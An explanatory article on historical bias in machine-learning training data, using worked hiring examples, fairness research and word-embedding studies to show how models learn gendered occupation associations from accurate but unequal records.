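# Historical bias in training data: gendered occupations, the Amazon hiring tool and Gemini image generation

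## What a model learns from records of the past

Historical bias is a source of harm in machine learning that arises when training data accurately describes a world that was unequal or unfair. Suppose a company has a complete and accurate record of every application it received over ten years and the decision it made on each one, but its managers preferred men to women with the same qualifications during that time. If the company trains a model on this record to pick out promising applicants, the model will learn to favor men because the record accurately reflects the managers' decisions.

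Books and web pages associate nursing with women and engineering with men, and a model trained on that text learns the same associations. This happens in settings other than hiring, but the mechanism is easiest to see with résumés.

### How a record becomes a preference

Machine learning means, roughly, having a computer work out a rule from examples instead of writing the rule by hand. The examples are the training data. In the hiring case, each example is one past applicant. The facts on the résumé, such as degree, college and years of experience, are the features. The label is the outcome the model has to predict, here "hired" or "not hired". During training, the computer repeatedly adjusts the model so that its predictions come closer to the labels. The company can then feed in a new résumé, which has features but no label yet, and get back a score that estimates the chance that the company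 would have hired this person.

The training data doesn't show which past decisions were good, and training rewards the model only for matching them. Suppose 500 men and 500 women applied, all equally qualified, and the company hired 100 of the men and 50 of the women. Suppose also that gender is the only feature. A common way to grade predictions is the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between each prediction and the outcome (1 for hired, 0 for not hired). The error is lowest, at 0.125, when the model predicts a 20% chance of being hired for every man and a 10% chance for every woman, which are the rates in the record. Predicting 15% for everyone would give an error of 0.1275. The difference is small, but training favors the lower error and so pushes the model toward unequal predictions.

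*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that models identify patterns in their training data, and so they reproduce unfair patterns to the extent that those patterns are predictive. A model's output can also be more skewed than its data, which researchers call amplification. Suppose a third of the people a company hired in the past were women, and a simple model trained on those records scores every man above every woman. If at least 150 men apply and the company hires the 150 applicants with the highest scores, all of them will be men. A real model has many features, and its scores for men and women would overlap, so the result would be less stark, but a cutoff can still turn a modest gap in scores into a large gap in decisions.

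Deleting the gender column may not remove the bias, because other features can carry the same information. If a résumé names a women's college, the college works as a proxy for gender, meaning a recorded feature that stands in for it. The company in the example hired women at half the rate of men, so a model that has never seen a gender column can still learn to give that college's graduates lower scores. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls simply removing the protected attribute naive for this reason.

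People also choose proxies on purpose. A company cannot record ability directly, so it records something related to it, like a manager's rating. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, the MIT computer scientists Suresh and Guttag (2021) describe a man who trains a model on résumés and human-assigned ratings to predict which job candidates are suitable. The model rates women as suitable much less often than men. He collects many more examples of women, but the model's behavior does not change, because the new examples have the same kind of rating as the old ones.

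The plain case has a version of this problem too. The label "hired" accurately records whom the company hired, but it is only a proxy, and possibly a poor one, for who would be good at the job. The company has a measurement problem on top of its historical one if it treats the model's predictions of who would be hired as predictions of who would do the job well.

Ordinary testing will not catch any of this. Developers normally hold back part of the data to test the finished model. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, 600 of 1,000 records are used for training, 100 for comparing versions and 300 for the final test. But the held-back records come from the same ten years of decisions, so a model that prefers men does well on them. Many formal checks for bias have the same weakness because, as *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) points out, most statistical measures of model bias treat the recorded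 label as the correct answer.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Much of the confusion around this subject comes from the word "bias", which has a technical meaning and a moral one. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is systematically wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) gives the example of selection bias, the error in an estimate when some members of a population are more likely than others to be sampled. In everyday speech and in law, bias means prejudice, as when a juror judges from preconceived notions instead of weighing the facts.

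Data can reflect unfair treatment without being statistically biased, as the hiring record does. It covers every applicant, and every entry is true. A model that gives women a 10% chance of being hired makes no systematic error either, since the company did hire 10% of them. But the model will still treat women unfairly, as the company did.

Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument about crime. Arrest records are a bad measure of crime, partly because police arrest people from some groups more readily than others. Perfectly measured crime data would be free of statistical bias, but they argue it would still be biased in the moral sense, because crime rates reflect objectionable features of society, including how it defines crime. They call this second kind of bias "societal bias".

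The field took some time to recognize the difference. For the first few decades, Ferrara writes, developers judged their systems by a single number, such as accuracy, and assumed that a system built this way was neutral. But a system can be very accurate on average and still discriminate. One of Ferrara's examples is a credit model that maximizes overall profit but denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data carries the effects of redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighborhoods on racial grounds. The AI Now Institute also warned that some people have a vested interest in limiting the discussion to the statistical meaning of bias. Companies with accurate records benefit from that meaning because it gives them nothing to answer for.

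People often say that social assumptions "distort" the data. For historical bias this is the wrong way round. The managers' assumptions about women did not change what the clerk wrote down. They changed who got the job, and the clerk wrote that down correctly. If prejudice had distorted the record, somebody could compare the record with the facts and repair it. Here the comparison would turn up nothing, because the facts are the problem. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) makes the point in general terms: societal bias includes injustices that an algorithm can reproduce accurately, and by reproducing them, reinforce. (Social assumptions can distort measurements too, as with arrests, or with a manager who underrates women. That is a separate fault with separate repairs.)

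### Where the idea comes from

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum wrote about "preexisting bias" in computer systems, meaning bias that exists in society before anyone builds the system. Twenty years later, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker gave an example very close to the hiring case in the first AI Now report. In their example, which Katyal (2019) retells in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, someone uses data on job promotions to predict career success, but the data comes from an industry that systematically promoted men instead of women. Crawford and Whittaker distinguish this from errors in collecting the data, such as a faulty method. Cleaning the data or improving the method can often deal with a collection error, but the promotions problem may call for politically contentious changes.

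In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) then sorted the sources of harm into five types, based on the steps of building and testing a model. The 2021 version has seven, adding learning bias, which comes from choices about how to train the model, and deployment bias, which comes from using a model for something other than its intended purpose. Historical bias comes first in both versions because it exists before anyone collects data.

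Under Suresh and Guttag's 2021 definition, flawless measurement and sampling don't rule out historical bias, because a model can still do harm by learning from the world "as it is or was". Their 2019 definition referred only to the world "as it is", and to outcomes "that are not wanted" rather than harmful ones. Both changes are small but sensible. A company may have stopped favoring men years ago, but a model trained on its old files will still favor them. Suresh and Guttag also describe the whole process as cyclic, because the decisions people make with a model's help change the world that produces the next data. If the company hires the men its model selects, its next ten years of records will be just as accurate and have the same bias.

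Data cannot settle one part of the definition, whether an outcome is harmful, because that is a moral judgment. The 2019 paper therefore calls historical bias "a normative concern with the world as it is". Its example is an image search for "CEO". Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. Suresh and Guttag left the question of whether 5% of the pictures should show women to the people with a stake in the answer, including those whom the pictures affect. They noted that the decision could go against the data even if the data reflected the world perfectly. Google had already changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

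Whether a model should include past prejudices also depends on what it is for. *Bias in Machine Learning* considers a model of a bank's decisions. A model meant to predict those decisions should include the bank's prejudices, since they affect what the bank does, but a model meant to help the bank decide should leave them out. Similarly, an economist forecasting the company's hiring needs the model to include its preference for men, while a manager who wants help choosing whom to hire does not.

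Calling a model historically biased means that its output does harm, but it doesn't settle what output would be acceptable. This is a fair complaint against the concept. *Conservative AI and social inequality* observes that dealing with societal bias means either choosing one of several formal definitions of fairness or relying on an ad hoc notion of a desirable outcome.

### Allocative and representational harm

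A biased system can do two main kinds of harm. It does allocative harm when it withholds an opportunity or a resource, such as a job or a loan, from a group. It does representational harm when it stereotypes or demeans a group, even if no one loses a job or a loan as a result. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) traces this distinction in machine learning to Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, who presented it at a conference in 2017.

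The kind of harm to expect depends a good deal on what the system does. Allocative harm often arises in employment, finance and housing, according to *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a study of software that tags images. Image systems seldom hand out opportunities, but they can affect what people believe about a group, as when a search for "doctor" returns more images of men than of women.

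A single output can cause both allocative and representational harm. Suresh and Guttag describe a search engine that shows a disproportionate number of ads about criminal records for searches of African American names. If this leads to discrimination against people applying for loans, the harm is allocative. Even if it doesn't, the ads still spread a racial stereotype, which is a representational harm.

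Suresh and Guttag suggest that allocative harm gets more attention because people can measure it and more readily recognize it as harm. Representational harm is harder to define. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for using the word "harm" both for what a system does and for the effects of what it does, and propose keeping the two apart. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing a group (treating real differences between groups as if they did not exist) are things a system does; the harm is that such outputs entrench a social hierarchy. On their account, flattering and neutral stereotypes count as well as insulting ones. That seems right for occupations. A picture of a female nurse insults nobody, but if a system never draws male nurses, its pictures still present nursing as a job for women.

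Suresh and Guttag say that historical bias often involves representational harm, but the example of the company with the ten-year record shows that the harm can also be allocative. The best-known real case of allocative harm is Amazon's hiring tool, which learned from past résumés to prefer male applicants for jobs. The images that Google's Gemini model produced in 2024 are an example of representational harm. A correction for stereotyped images also affected requests where it was inappropriate, and the complaint was about how the images portrayed people.

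## How historical bias differs from sampling and measurement error

In the hiring example, the company's ten-year record was complete and correct. Real datasets usually also have gaps and mistakes, so a model can disadvantage women for reasons that have little to do with past injustice. The data may cover too few women or record the wrong things about them. These faults need different fixes, and a team that misidentifies the fault can spend months collecting data that doesn't fix the problem.

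### From the world to the dataset

People have certain abilities, incomes and jobs before anyone collects data about them. Someone then chooses which people to include in a dataset and what to record about each of them. Harm can arise at any of these stages.

Historical bias arises in the first step, the world itself. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, it is a problem with how X (people's real characteristics) or Y (the real outcome) is distributed across the whole population. If employers pay women less than men for the same work, even a perfect census of incomes will show women earning less.

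Representation bias occurs when the data under-represents part of the population, and the model then works worse for that part. Suresh and Guttag's example is ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labeled images. About 45% of them come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on them is worse at recognizing bridegrooms in photographs from Pakistan or India. The cause in that case is uneven sampling, or sampling bias, but a careful sample can have the problem too. A careful sample of people in Boston may not represent people in Indianapolis. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, a model has less data about them to learn from, even when 5% matches their share of the population.

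Measurement bias comes from what people record. The proxy they choose may be poor, or it may work differently for different groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used health care algorithm that was supposed to find the patients with the greatest medical needs but used the cost of their care as the proxy for need. As a result, it favored white patients over Black patients. People can also apply a sound proxy unevenly. If a company monitors one factory more strictly than another, it will find more errors there, even if the workers are equally careful.

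Suresh and Guttag open their paper with two colleagues who seem to have the same problem. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the training data included too few women with heart attacks, so she adds more of their records and retrains the model, which then gets better at detecting heart attacks in women. Her co-worker, the man from the previous section, added many more women to his file of rated job candidates and saw no change.

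In the heart-attack data, the connection between women's symptoms and their labels was sound, but the model hadn't seen enough cases to learn it. In the job data, the connection itself was wrong, because the people giving the ratings marked women down in both the old and new examples. By collecting more data, the researcher also assumed that the heart-attack labels were accurate enough, which she may not have checked. Some groups get a diagnosis less often than others with the same condition, and if doctors at her hospital had overlooked heart attacks in women, the extra records would have had the same mistakes.

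### The same gap with a hundred times the data

In a hypothetical file of 1,000 past applicants, 800 are men and 200 are women, and the women are as able as the men. Recruiters hired 240 of the men (30%) and 20 of the women (10%), a gap of 20 percentage points.

Some of that gap could be due to chance. When a share p of n people get hired, the variance of the estimated rate is p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.3 × 0.7 / 800, or about 0.00026, for the men and 0.1 × 0.9 / 200, or 0.00045, for the women. The square root of the sum is about 0.027, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5 points. So the recruiters' underlying preference for men is probably between 15 and 25 points. The women account for more than half of the uncertainty because they are only a fifth of the file.

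Suppose the company finds a hundred times as many records of the same recruiters' decisions: 80,000 men, of whom they hired 24,000, and 20,000 women, of whom they hired 2,000. The margin of error shrinks by a factor of ten, the square root of 100, to about 0.5 points, but the gap is still 20 points. The extra records give the company a much more precise estimate of how its recruiters treated women, but they don't change that treatment.

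More data reduces random sampling error, but it doesn't fix every sampling problem. Suppose instead that the recruiters had hired 30% of the women too, about 77 out of 257, but the data team never opened an archive containing the files of 57 hired women. The team would see 200 women and 20 hires, as before. A hundred times as many records would show the same 20-point gap if the same share of hired women's files were missing, whereas adding the archived files would close it.

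Or suppose the recruiters hired 60 of the 200 women, but the software recorded 40 of them as "not hired" because they came through an agency. A bigger file would also repeat that mistake, but correcting the 40 entries would remove the gap. In the original example, the company has no missing files to find or wrong entries to correct.

People often suggest balancing the data, usually by oversampling the smaller group, but this doesn't change the hiring rate within each group. If the company put each woman's record into the file four times, there would be 800 records of women, including 80 hires. Women would make up half of the file instead of a fifth, and 25% of the hires instead of just under 8%. But 80 out of 800 is still 10%, so a model that sees only gender would still predict 30% for men and 10% for women.

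Oversampling does give the women's records more weight in training. Training minimizes the average error, and in the original file the men count for four times as much as the women. If experience improved women's chances of being hired less than men's, a simple model would mostly learn the men's pattern and apply it to everyone. After the copying, the two groups count equally. This helps against representation bias, but here a model that fits the women's records better also learns more accurately how the recruiters treated them. The copies also add no information. Someone who mistook the 800 records for 800 different women would calculate a margin of error of just under 4 points, which is too narrow for a sample of 200.

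Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that a deliberately skewed sample might counter historical bias. In this file, copying only the 20 hired women so that each appears four times would raise the women's hiring rate to about 31%. Reweighting, a standard correction method, has a similar effect but uses weights instead of copies. The file would then no longer reflect what the recruiters did, and somebody would have to decide what it should reflect.

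### Is historical bias only measurement bias in the label?

Suresh and Guttag class the job ratings as measurement bias, because a rating is a person's judgment standing in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. But a recruiter's hiring decision is also a judgment of ability. If the women in the file were as able as the men, recruiters judging by ability would have hired about 60 of them. They hired 20, so about 40 women have the wrong label. Why not call this measurement bias and drop the idea of historical bias?

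This objection has some mathematical support. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) presents a method for training a model on biased data when something is known about the bias. It describes a prejudiced label as a fair label that has some probability of being flipped, depending on the person's group. In one example, 10% of the people in a poor neighborhood who could repay a loan are refused one anyway. When past injustice has changed people's real outcomes, the same template can describe how the outcomes in the data differ from those of a fairer world. A training algorithm may be unable to distinguish a false label from a true label that reflects an unfair world.

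Data can carry historical bias even when no label is wrong. Suppose a country keeps a complete register of its engineers, and 15% are women. Everyone on the register really is an engineer, so the label "engineer" isn't a proxy for anything, and there is nothing to correct. A model that learns from this register to draw engineers will still mostly draw men, and if it draws almost nobody else, it may strengthen the belief that engineering is for men. By contrast, a manager who gives a woman a 3 where he would have given an equally good man a 4 records something false about her work, which a better rating procedure could correct. His prejudice may have a long history, but the fault in the data is measurement error.

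The label "hired" can be either, depending on what the company wants the model to predict. Suresh and Guttag say themselves that their categories are not mutually exclusive. (Amazon's tool, which learned from past résumés, is historical bias with a measurement problem on top.)

It often helps to ask whether the disadvantage changed the outcome or only the record of it. Adriaensen and colleagues give an example of each. An employer who wants to know how stable someone's working life is might count the days they worked in the past three years. This makes women who took maternity leave look less stable, although they are no less likely to stay in the job. By contrast, people whom employers have discriminated against for years may have lower incomes as a result, and so they really do default on loans more often. The bank has recorded their incomes and defaults correctly.

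Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, have a good answer to anyone who defends the objection by saying that the defaults are a bad measure of how these people would repay in a fair world. They separate the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop and the record of those abilities. Measurement bias comes between ability and record. They call the bias between potential and ability "life's bias", and it includes differences in schools and in parents' income and connections.

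They illustrate this with an example from Reuben Binns, in which credit histories show women repaying loans less often than men. Lenders might have been more lenient with men who paid late, which is measurement bias. Or women might more often be single parents and find repayment harder, which is life's bias. In the first case, a bank that lends to more women loses nothing, because they are as good at repaying as the men. In the second, it will probably lose money unless it changes something else, such as offering longer loans at lower interest. If the bank treats both cases as measurement bias, it will look for a better credit score even when women have trouble repaying because of the cost of raising a child alone.

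Hellman (2023), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, makes a similar distinction for moral reasons. Past injustice sometimes makes data inaccurate, and improving its accuracy then makes decisions fairer. In other cases, injustice leaves people with real differences in skills, health or wealth, and more accurate data does not make decisions fairer. So the objection is right about much hiring data, where a prejudiced person supplied the label that stands for ability, but not in general.

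### Two worldviews

The worked example assumed that the women were as able as the men, but a real file would not include that fact. Suppose the recruiters hired every suitable man and no unsuitable applicants, but may have turned away some suitable women out of prejudice. Perhaps 30% of the women were suitable and the recruiters turned away two thirds of them, or 20% were suitable and they turned away half, or 10% were suitable and they turned away none. In all three cases they hired 20 women out of 200, and a hundred times as much data would not show which case is the real one. Adriaensen and colleagues' method has the same limit. It cannot learn both the amount of bias and the correct labels from biased data alone, because more than one answer fits equally well. Someone has to supply the amount of bias from background knowledge, or from a small set of cases where both the biased and the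 correct labels are known.

Without such evidence, people rely on an assumption. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two assumptions that researchers often make without saying so. The paper separates the qualities on which an employer would like to base a decision (the "construct space") from what the employer can observe (the "observed space"). An applicant's knowledge of the job belongs to the construct space, and years of experience in a similar job belong to the observed space.

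People who hold the worldview "what you see is what you get" assume that the observed data closely matches people's actual characteristics. Formally, the distance between any two people in the data differs from the actual distance between them by no more than a tiny amount, such as 0.01, so applicants who look similar on paper are similar in fact. People who hold the worldview "we're all equal" assume that the groups have similar abilities for the task, whatever the observations suggest. On this view, a gap in the observed data comes from how the data was produced.

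Friedler and colleagues define fairness as giving similar people similar decisions, and they show that guaranteeing it requires assuming that what you see is what you get. Guaranteeing that a system doesn't discriminate between groups requires assuming that the groups are equal. In the worked example, an employer who makes the first assumption would take the hiring rates as evidence that fewer of the women were suitable, and would accept a model that selects women at a third of the men's rate. An employer who makes the second would blame the recruiters and might require demographic parity, meaning that the model must select the same share of each group.

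Both employers have the same file, but it can't settle their disagreement. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) explains why, using the example of predicting who will reoffend. Arrest rates may differ between groups that reoffend equally often, but researchers usually can't measure the true reoffending rates, so any claim that they are equal or unequal is an assumption.

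The register of engineers doesn't fit this pair of worldviews well. It is accurate, as "what you see is what you get" assumes, but something may still be wrong. Hertweck and colleagues point out that "we're all equal" can mean that the groups have equal abilities now or that they were born with equal potential. Friedler and colleagues noticed this but kept the two meanings together because the mathematics comes out the same. Someone can believe that girls and boys have the same potential for engineering and also that fewer women than men now have an engineer's skills. Many people who worry about historical bias hold this view.

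Even if groups start with equal potential, that doesn't show that a difference in their results is unjust. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of parents reading bedtime stories to their children. If this raises the children's IQ and is more common in some cultures than in others, the groups will have different average scores despite starting with the same potential. Some philosophers think this difference is not unjust, but luck egalitarians think it is, because they object to inequalities for which people are not responsible. The two sides could disagree about whether the difference is unjust even if they agreed on every fact about reading and IQ scores.

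So calling data historically biased relies on a moral premise that statistics cannot supply. Researchers might estimate how much of the shortage of female engineers comes from discrimination by employers, how much from schools and how much from what women say they want. But suppose some women don't want to be engineers because they grew up seeing only male ones. Whether their choice makes the gap acceptable is a question about justice that a larger survey won't answer. Under Suresh and Guttag's definition, which depends on whether the model's output is harmful, people don't have to trace the causes of the gap, but they still have to make a moral judgment.

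*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues that a prediction model should capture the world as it is, including its injustices, and that the people who turn predictions into decisions should do the correcting. This is a serious argument, because nobody can correct an inequality that the model has hidden. According to Baumann, for example, Austria's public employment service scored jobseekers on their employment potential and gave systematically lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programs. If those scores were accurate, the fault would lie in the rule for using them, since the service could have treated a low score as a reason to give someone more help.

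This division of labor works when the prediction is accurate and a separate decision follows it. A model trained on prejudiced ratings isn't accurate. When an image generator draws an engineer, the user usually gets the picture directly, with no official in between to correct it.

### Checking a real dataset

A team that finds a gap between groups in its dataset can start by checking the sample, which is usually the easiest thing to examine. It can compare the people in the data with the people it will use the model on, and compare the model's error rates across groups. If one group has more errors, the team can add good data on that group and see whether the errors fall, as the heart-attack researcher did. If they do, representation bias caused at least part of the problem.

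A dataset could have equal numbers of men and women and still lead to errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses facial recognition software that was less accurate for women. Some researchers traced this to the use of celebrities in the training photographs. Female celebrities tend to wear more makeup than other women, so the software learned to treat makeup as a sign that a face was a woman's.

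The sample may also lack outcomes that nobody observed. A bank doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an employer doesn't find out how rejected applicants would have performed. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, warn that assuming every refused borrower would have defaulted is especially harmful to marginalized groups. In their simulations, a lender that was more willing to approve people the model was uncertain about could improve measures of fairness without reducing returns. An employer could try something similar by hiring a few people whom the model would reject, but Lee and colleagues note that such experiments introduce chance into the decision and may be unacceptable or even illegal in employment.

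To check for measurement bias, the team needs a more accurate measure for at least some of the people, so that it can see whether the usual one is wrong more often for one group. Adriaensen and colleagues use a dataset of 856 students that includes both their real exam results and annotators' guesses about who had passed. Other researchers had primed the annotators to be biased against male students. When Adriaensen and colleagues tested several correction methods, the competing methods appeared to do better than their own when judged against the biased guesses, but their own did better when judged against the real results. A team that had only the guesses would have picked the wrong method and seen no sign of the mistake.

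The better measure may be prejudiced too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who judges applicants' reliability from their references. If former employers forgive men for missing work more readily than women, a second reference may just repeat the prejudice in the first. In the worked example, the company could compare how the 240 men and 20 women it hired performed. If the women did better on average, the recruiters may have held them to a higher standard. This is only a hint, because the averages also depend on how ability is spread within each group, and the performance scores probably came from a manager, who may also be prejudiced.

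If the sample is representative and the labels are accurate, any remaining gap may be historical bias. The team could first split the data by year. If the gap has closed in recent years, the old records are out of date, and dropping them may be enough. Suresh and Guttag classify this mismatch with today's population as a form of representation bias. If the gap is still there, the team has to look outside the data. Suresh and Guttag say that recognizing historical bias requires knowing how discrimination has worked in that field. For a company, that could mean finding out what its hiring rules were, or whether hiring rates changed when new managers arrived.

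A leftover gap doesn't prove historical bias, since it may come from an undiscovered measurement error or from a difference that nobody considers unjust. Historical bias can also exist without a gap. In the worked example, only 200 of the 1,000 applicants were women. If the recruiters had hired 30% of the women, as they did of the men, no comparison of hiring rates would have shown a problem. But the company would have hired 240 men and 60 women, and perhaps so few women applied because they had heard how it treated them. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of fairness checks, because a check limited to applicants can miss unfairness in how they came to apply, such as discrimination against would-be borrowers before they fill in a loan application.

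## How written text ties occupations to gender

A model trained on enough news stories and web pages learns which jobs go with which gender, because it learns from the words that people put near each other. This happens even though ordinary text, unlike the hiring record in the earlier examples, has no row for each applicant or label for each decision, and a journalist who writes about a nurse isn't trying to record how many nurses are women. Much of the early research on these associations used word embeddings, the lists of numbers that many language programs use to represent words.

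### From neighboring words to numbers

Word embeddings rely on an old idea in linguistics that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. GloVe, a standard algorithm for making them, first counts how often each word appears near every other word (for example, within ten words) in a large collection of text. It then compresses these counts into a vector for each word, which is a list of about 300 numbers.

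An invented example with only three neighboring words shows the arithmetic without the compression. The first three columns show how many times each word appears near "children", "machine" and "appointment".

| Word | children | machine | appointment | Similarity to "she" | Similarity to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| he | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| nurse | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
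| receptionist | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| engineer | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The last two columns show cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. For "nurse" and "she", the sum is 8 × 6 + 1 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 62. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 9 for "nurse" and 7 for "she", so the similarity is 62/(9 × 7), or 0.98. For "nurse" and "he" it is 34/63, or 0.54. A word that appeared ten times as often near the same neighbors would have the same similarities, because dividing by the length cancels out how common the word is.

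So "nurse" is nearer to "she" and "engineer" is nearer to "he". The table doesn't show "nurse" appearing next to "she", but the two words are close because both often appear near "children". A text could produce this result even if no sentence contained both words.

### Analogies and the gender direction

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a word2vec embedding made from Google News articles. People already knew that such embeddings could solve analogies by subtraction. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so a program can work out that man is to king as woman is to queen. The same arithmetic gave "homemaker" as the female counterpart of "computer programmer".

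Bolukbasi and colleagues used a program to search for pairs of words whose difference ran nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". Ten American crowd workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of the workers judging a pair called it a stereotype in 29 cases (19%), including nurse and surgeon, and appropriate in 72, such as queen and king.

The analogies made the paper famous, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The usual method for solving them does not allow the answer to repeat a word from the question. For "man is to doctor as woman is to ___", the program can't return "doctor", even when that is the nearest word. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argued in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that problems in how researchers used analogies had exaggerated some biases and perhaps hidden others, though they accepted that embeddings contain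 human biases.

Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations along the line from "he" to "she" in a word embedding made from news articles. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and philosopher were near the male end. The positions had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' opinions of which jobs were stereotypically male or female (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match). They also had a correlation of 0.81 with the positions in a GloVe embedding made from web pages, so the pattern isn't specific to journalists' writing or to one algorithm.

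Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a way to remove the bias. In the table, subtracting "he" from "she" gives the gender direction, (4, −4, 0), which means more "children", less "machine" and no difference in "appointment". Replacing the first two numbers for "nurse" with their average removes this direction, changing (8, 1, 4) to (4.5, 4.5, 4). "Nurse" then has a similarity of 0.91 to both "she" and "he". The researchers estimated the direction from ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and removed it from every word that was not gendered by definition, so "nurse" changed but "queen" kept its gender. The share of stereotyped analogies fell from 19% to 6%, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

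But in the toy example, this method leaves some of the gender pattern in place. After the same correction, "receptionist" becomes (4.5, 4.5, 6) and "engineer" becomes (6, 6, 1). "Nurse" is still closer to "receptionist" (0.98) than to "engineer" (0.90), because nurses and receptionists both deal with appointments. The correction didn't change the third number, since "she" and "he" don't differ in it, but that number still separates two jobs that women mostly do from one that men mostly do.

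Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this happens in real embeddings. They took the 500 words that leaned most toward women before the correction and the 500 that leaned most toward men, and had an algorithm sort the corrected vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction and about 50% for guessing. In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it predict the leanings of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, down from 98.3% before the correction. With a rival method, which tried to confine gender to one number during training so that users could drop that number, the classifier was right 96.5% of the time.

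Some of these words, like "bra" and "breastfeeding", are linked to women for reasons other than stereotype, so the figures probably overstate how much prejudice survived. The results for professions are more useful. How male a profession leaned correlated with the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbors at 0.75 before the correction and still at 0.61 afterwards. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the correction mostly hid the bias. They warned that a program for screening résumés could still learn to favor men by using stereotypically male words as proxies.

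### The match with the workforce

An embedding may place "nurse" near words for women just because most nurses are women. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) tested this in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, using ready-made GloVe vectors from a web crawl containing 840 billion words. For each of 50 occupations, they subtracted its average similarity to a set of male words from its average similarity to a set of female words, then adjusted for how much the similarities varied. (In the toy table, the subtraction alone gives 0.44 for "nurse" and −0.25 for "engineer".) The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women in 2015.

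Caliskan and colleagues also reproduced associations that psychologists had measured in people with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly someone pairs one idea with another. In the embedding, as in people, male names were more closely associated with careers and female names with family. Flowers were also associated with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. The model learned the harmless preference for flowers and the association between women and family through the same training, and the method had no way to distinguish them. The paper describes the link between occupations and gender as simply "veridical", or true to fact, so the link is a clear example of historical bias.

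Later comparisons found weaker correlations. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared the gender scores of 62 occupations with British employment statistics and found a correlation of 0.57. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) returned to the Google News embedding and found that women's share of American occupations explained about half of the variation in the scores, a correlation of about 0.71. These studies used different occupations and scoring methods, so the gap between 0.57 and 0.90 does not mean that British text is less accurate.

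A high correlation also doesn't show that the text reflects the actual percentages. Suppose women hold 60% of the jobs in one occupation and 40% in another, and a model learns 90% and 10%. If it exaggerates the differences between all other occupations in the same way, the correlation will be perfect even though the percentages are far off.

Garg and colleagues also tracked how the associations changed over time by comparing the census with separate embeddings for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, made from American books and other writing of the period. In every decade, occupations with more women were closer to words for women. From the 1950s to the 1990s, as women's share of these occupations rose, the average association moved from men toward an even balance. The associations of adjectives changed too, and the largest shift between neighboring decades came between the 1960s and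 the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words about competence, like "logical" and "intelligent", slowly moved toward women after 1960, while words about physical appearance hardly moved.

This makes embeddings useful to historians, but it also means that old books cause the same problem as training data that a company's old hiring files do. Adding newer text weakens the old associations but does not remove them.

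### Is text a faithful record?

People write about what seems worth mentioning, and often leave out what is ordinary. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* questioned the assumption that how often people write about something reflects how often it happens. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male nurse" was several times more common in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers take it for granted that a nurse is a woman. "Female quarterback" was likewise far more common than "male quarterback". Judging only by counts of these phrases, a program would wrongly infer that most nurses are men and most quarterbacks are women.

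The embedding still put "nurse" closer to women because it compares all the contexts in which words appear, and the phrase "male nurse" makes up only a small part of the contexts for "nurse". In the toy example, "nurse" would still appear near "children" despite a few mentions of male nurses. So embeddings can overcome this kind of reporting bias, at least in some cases.

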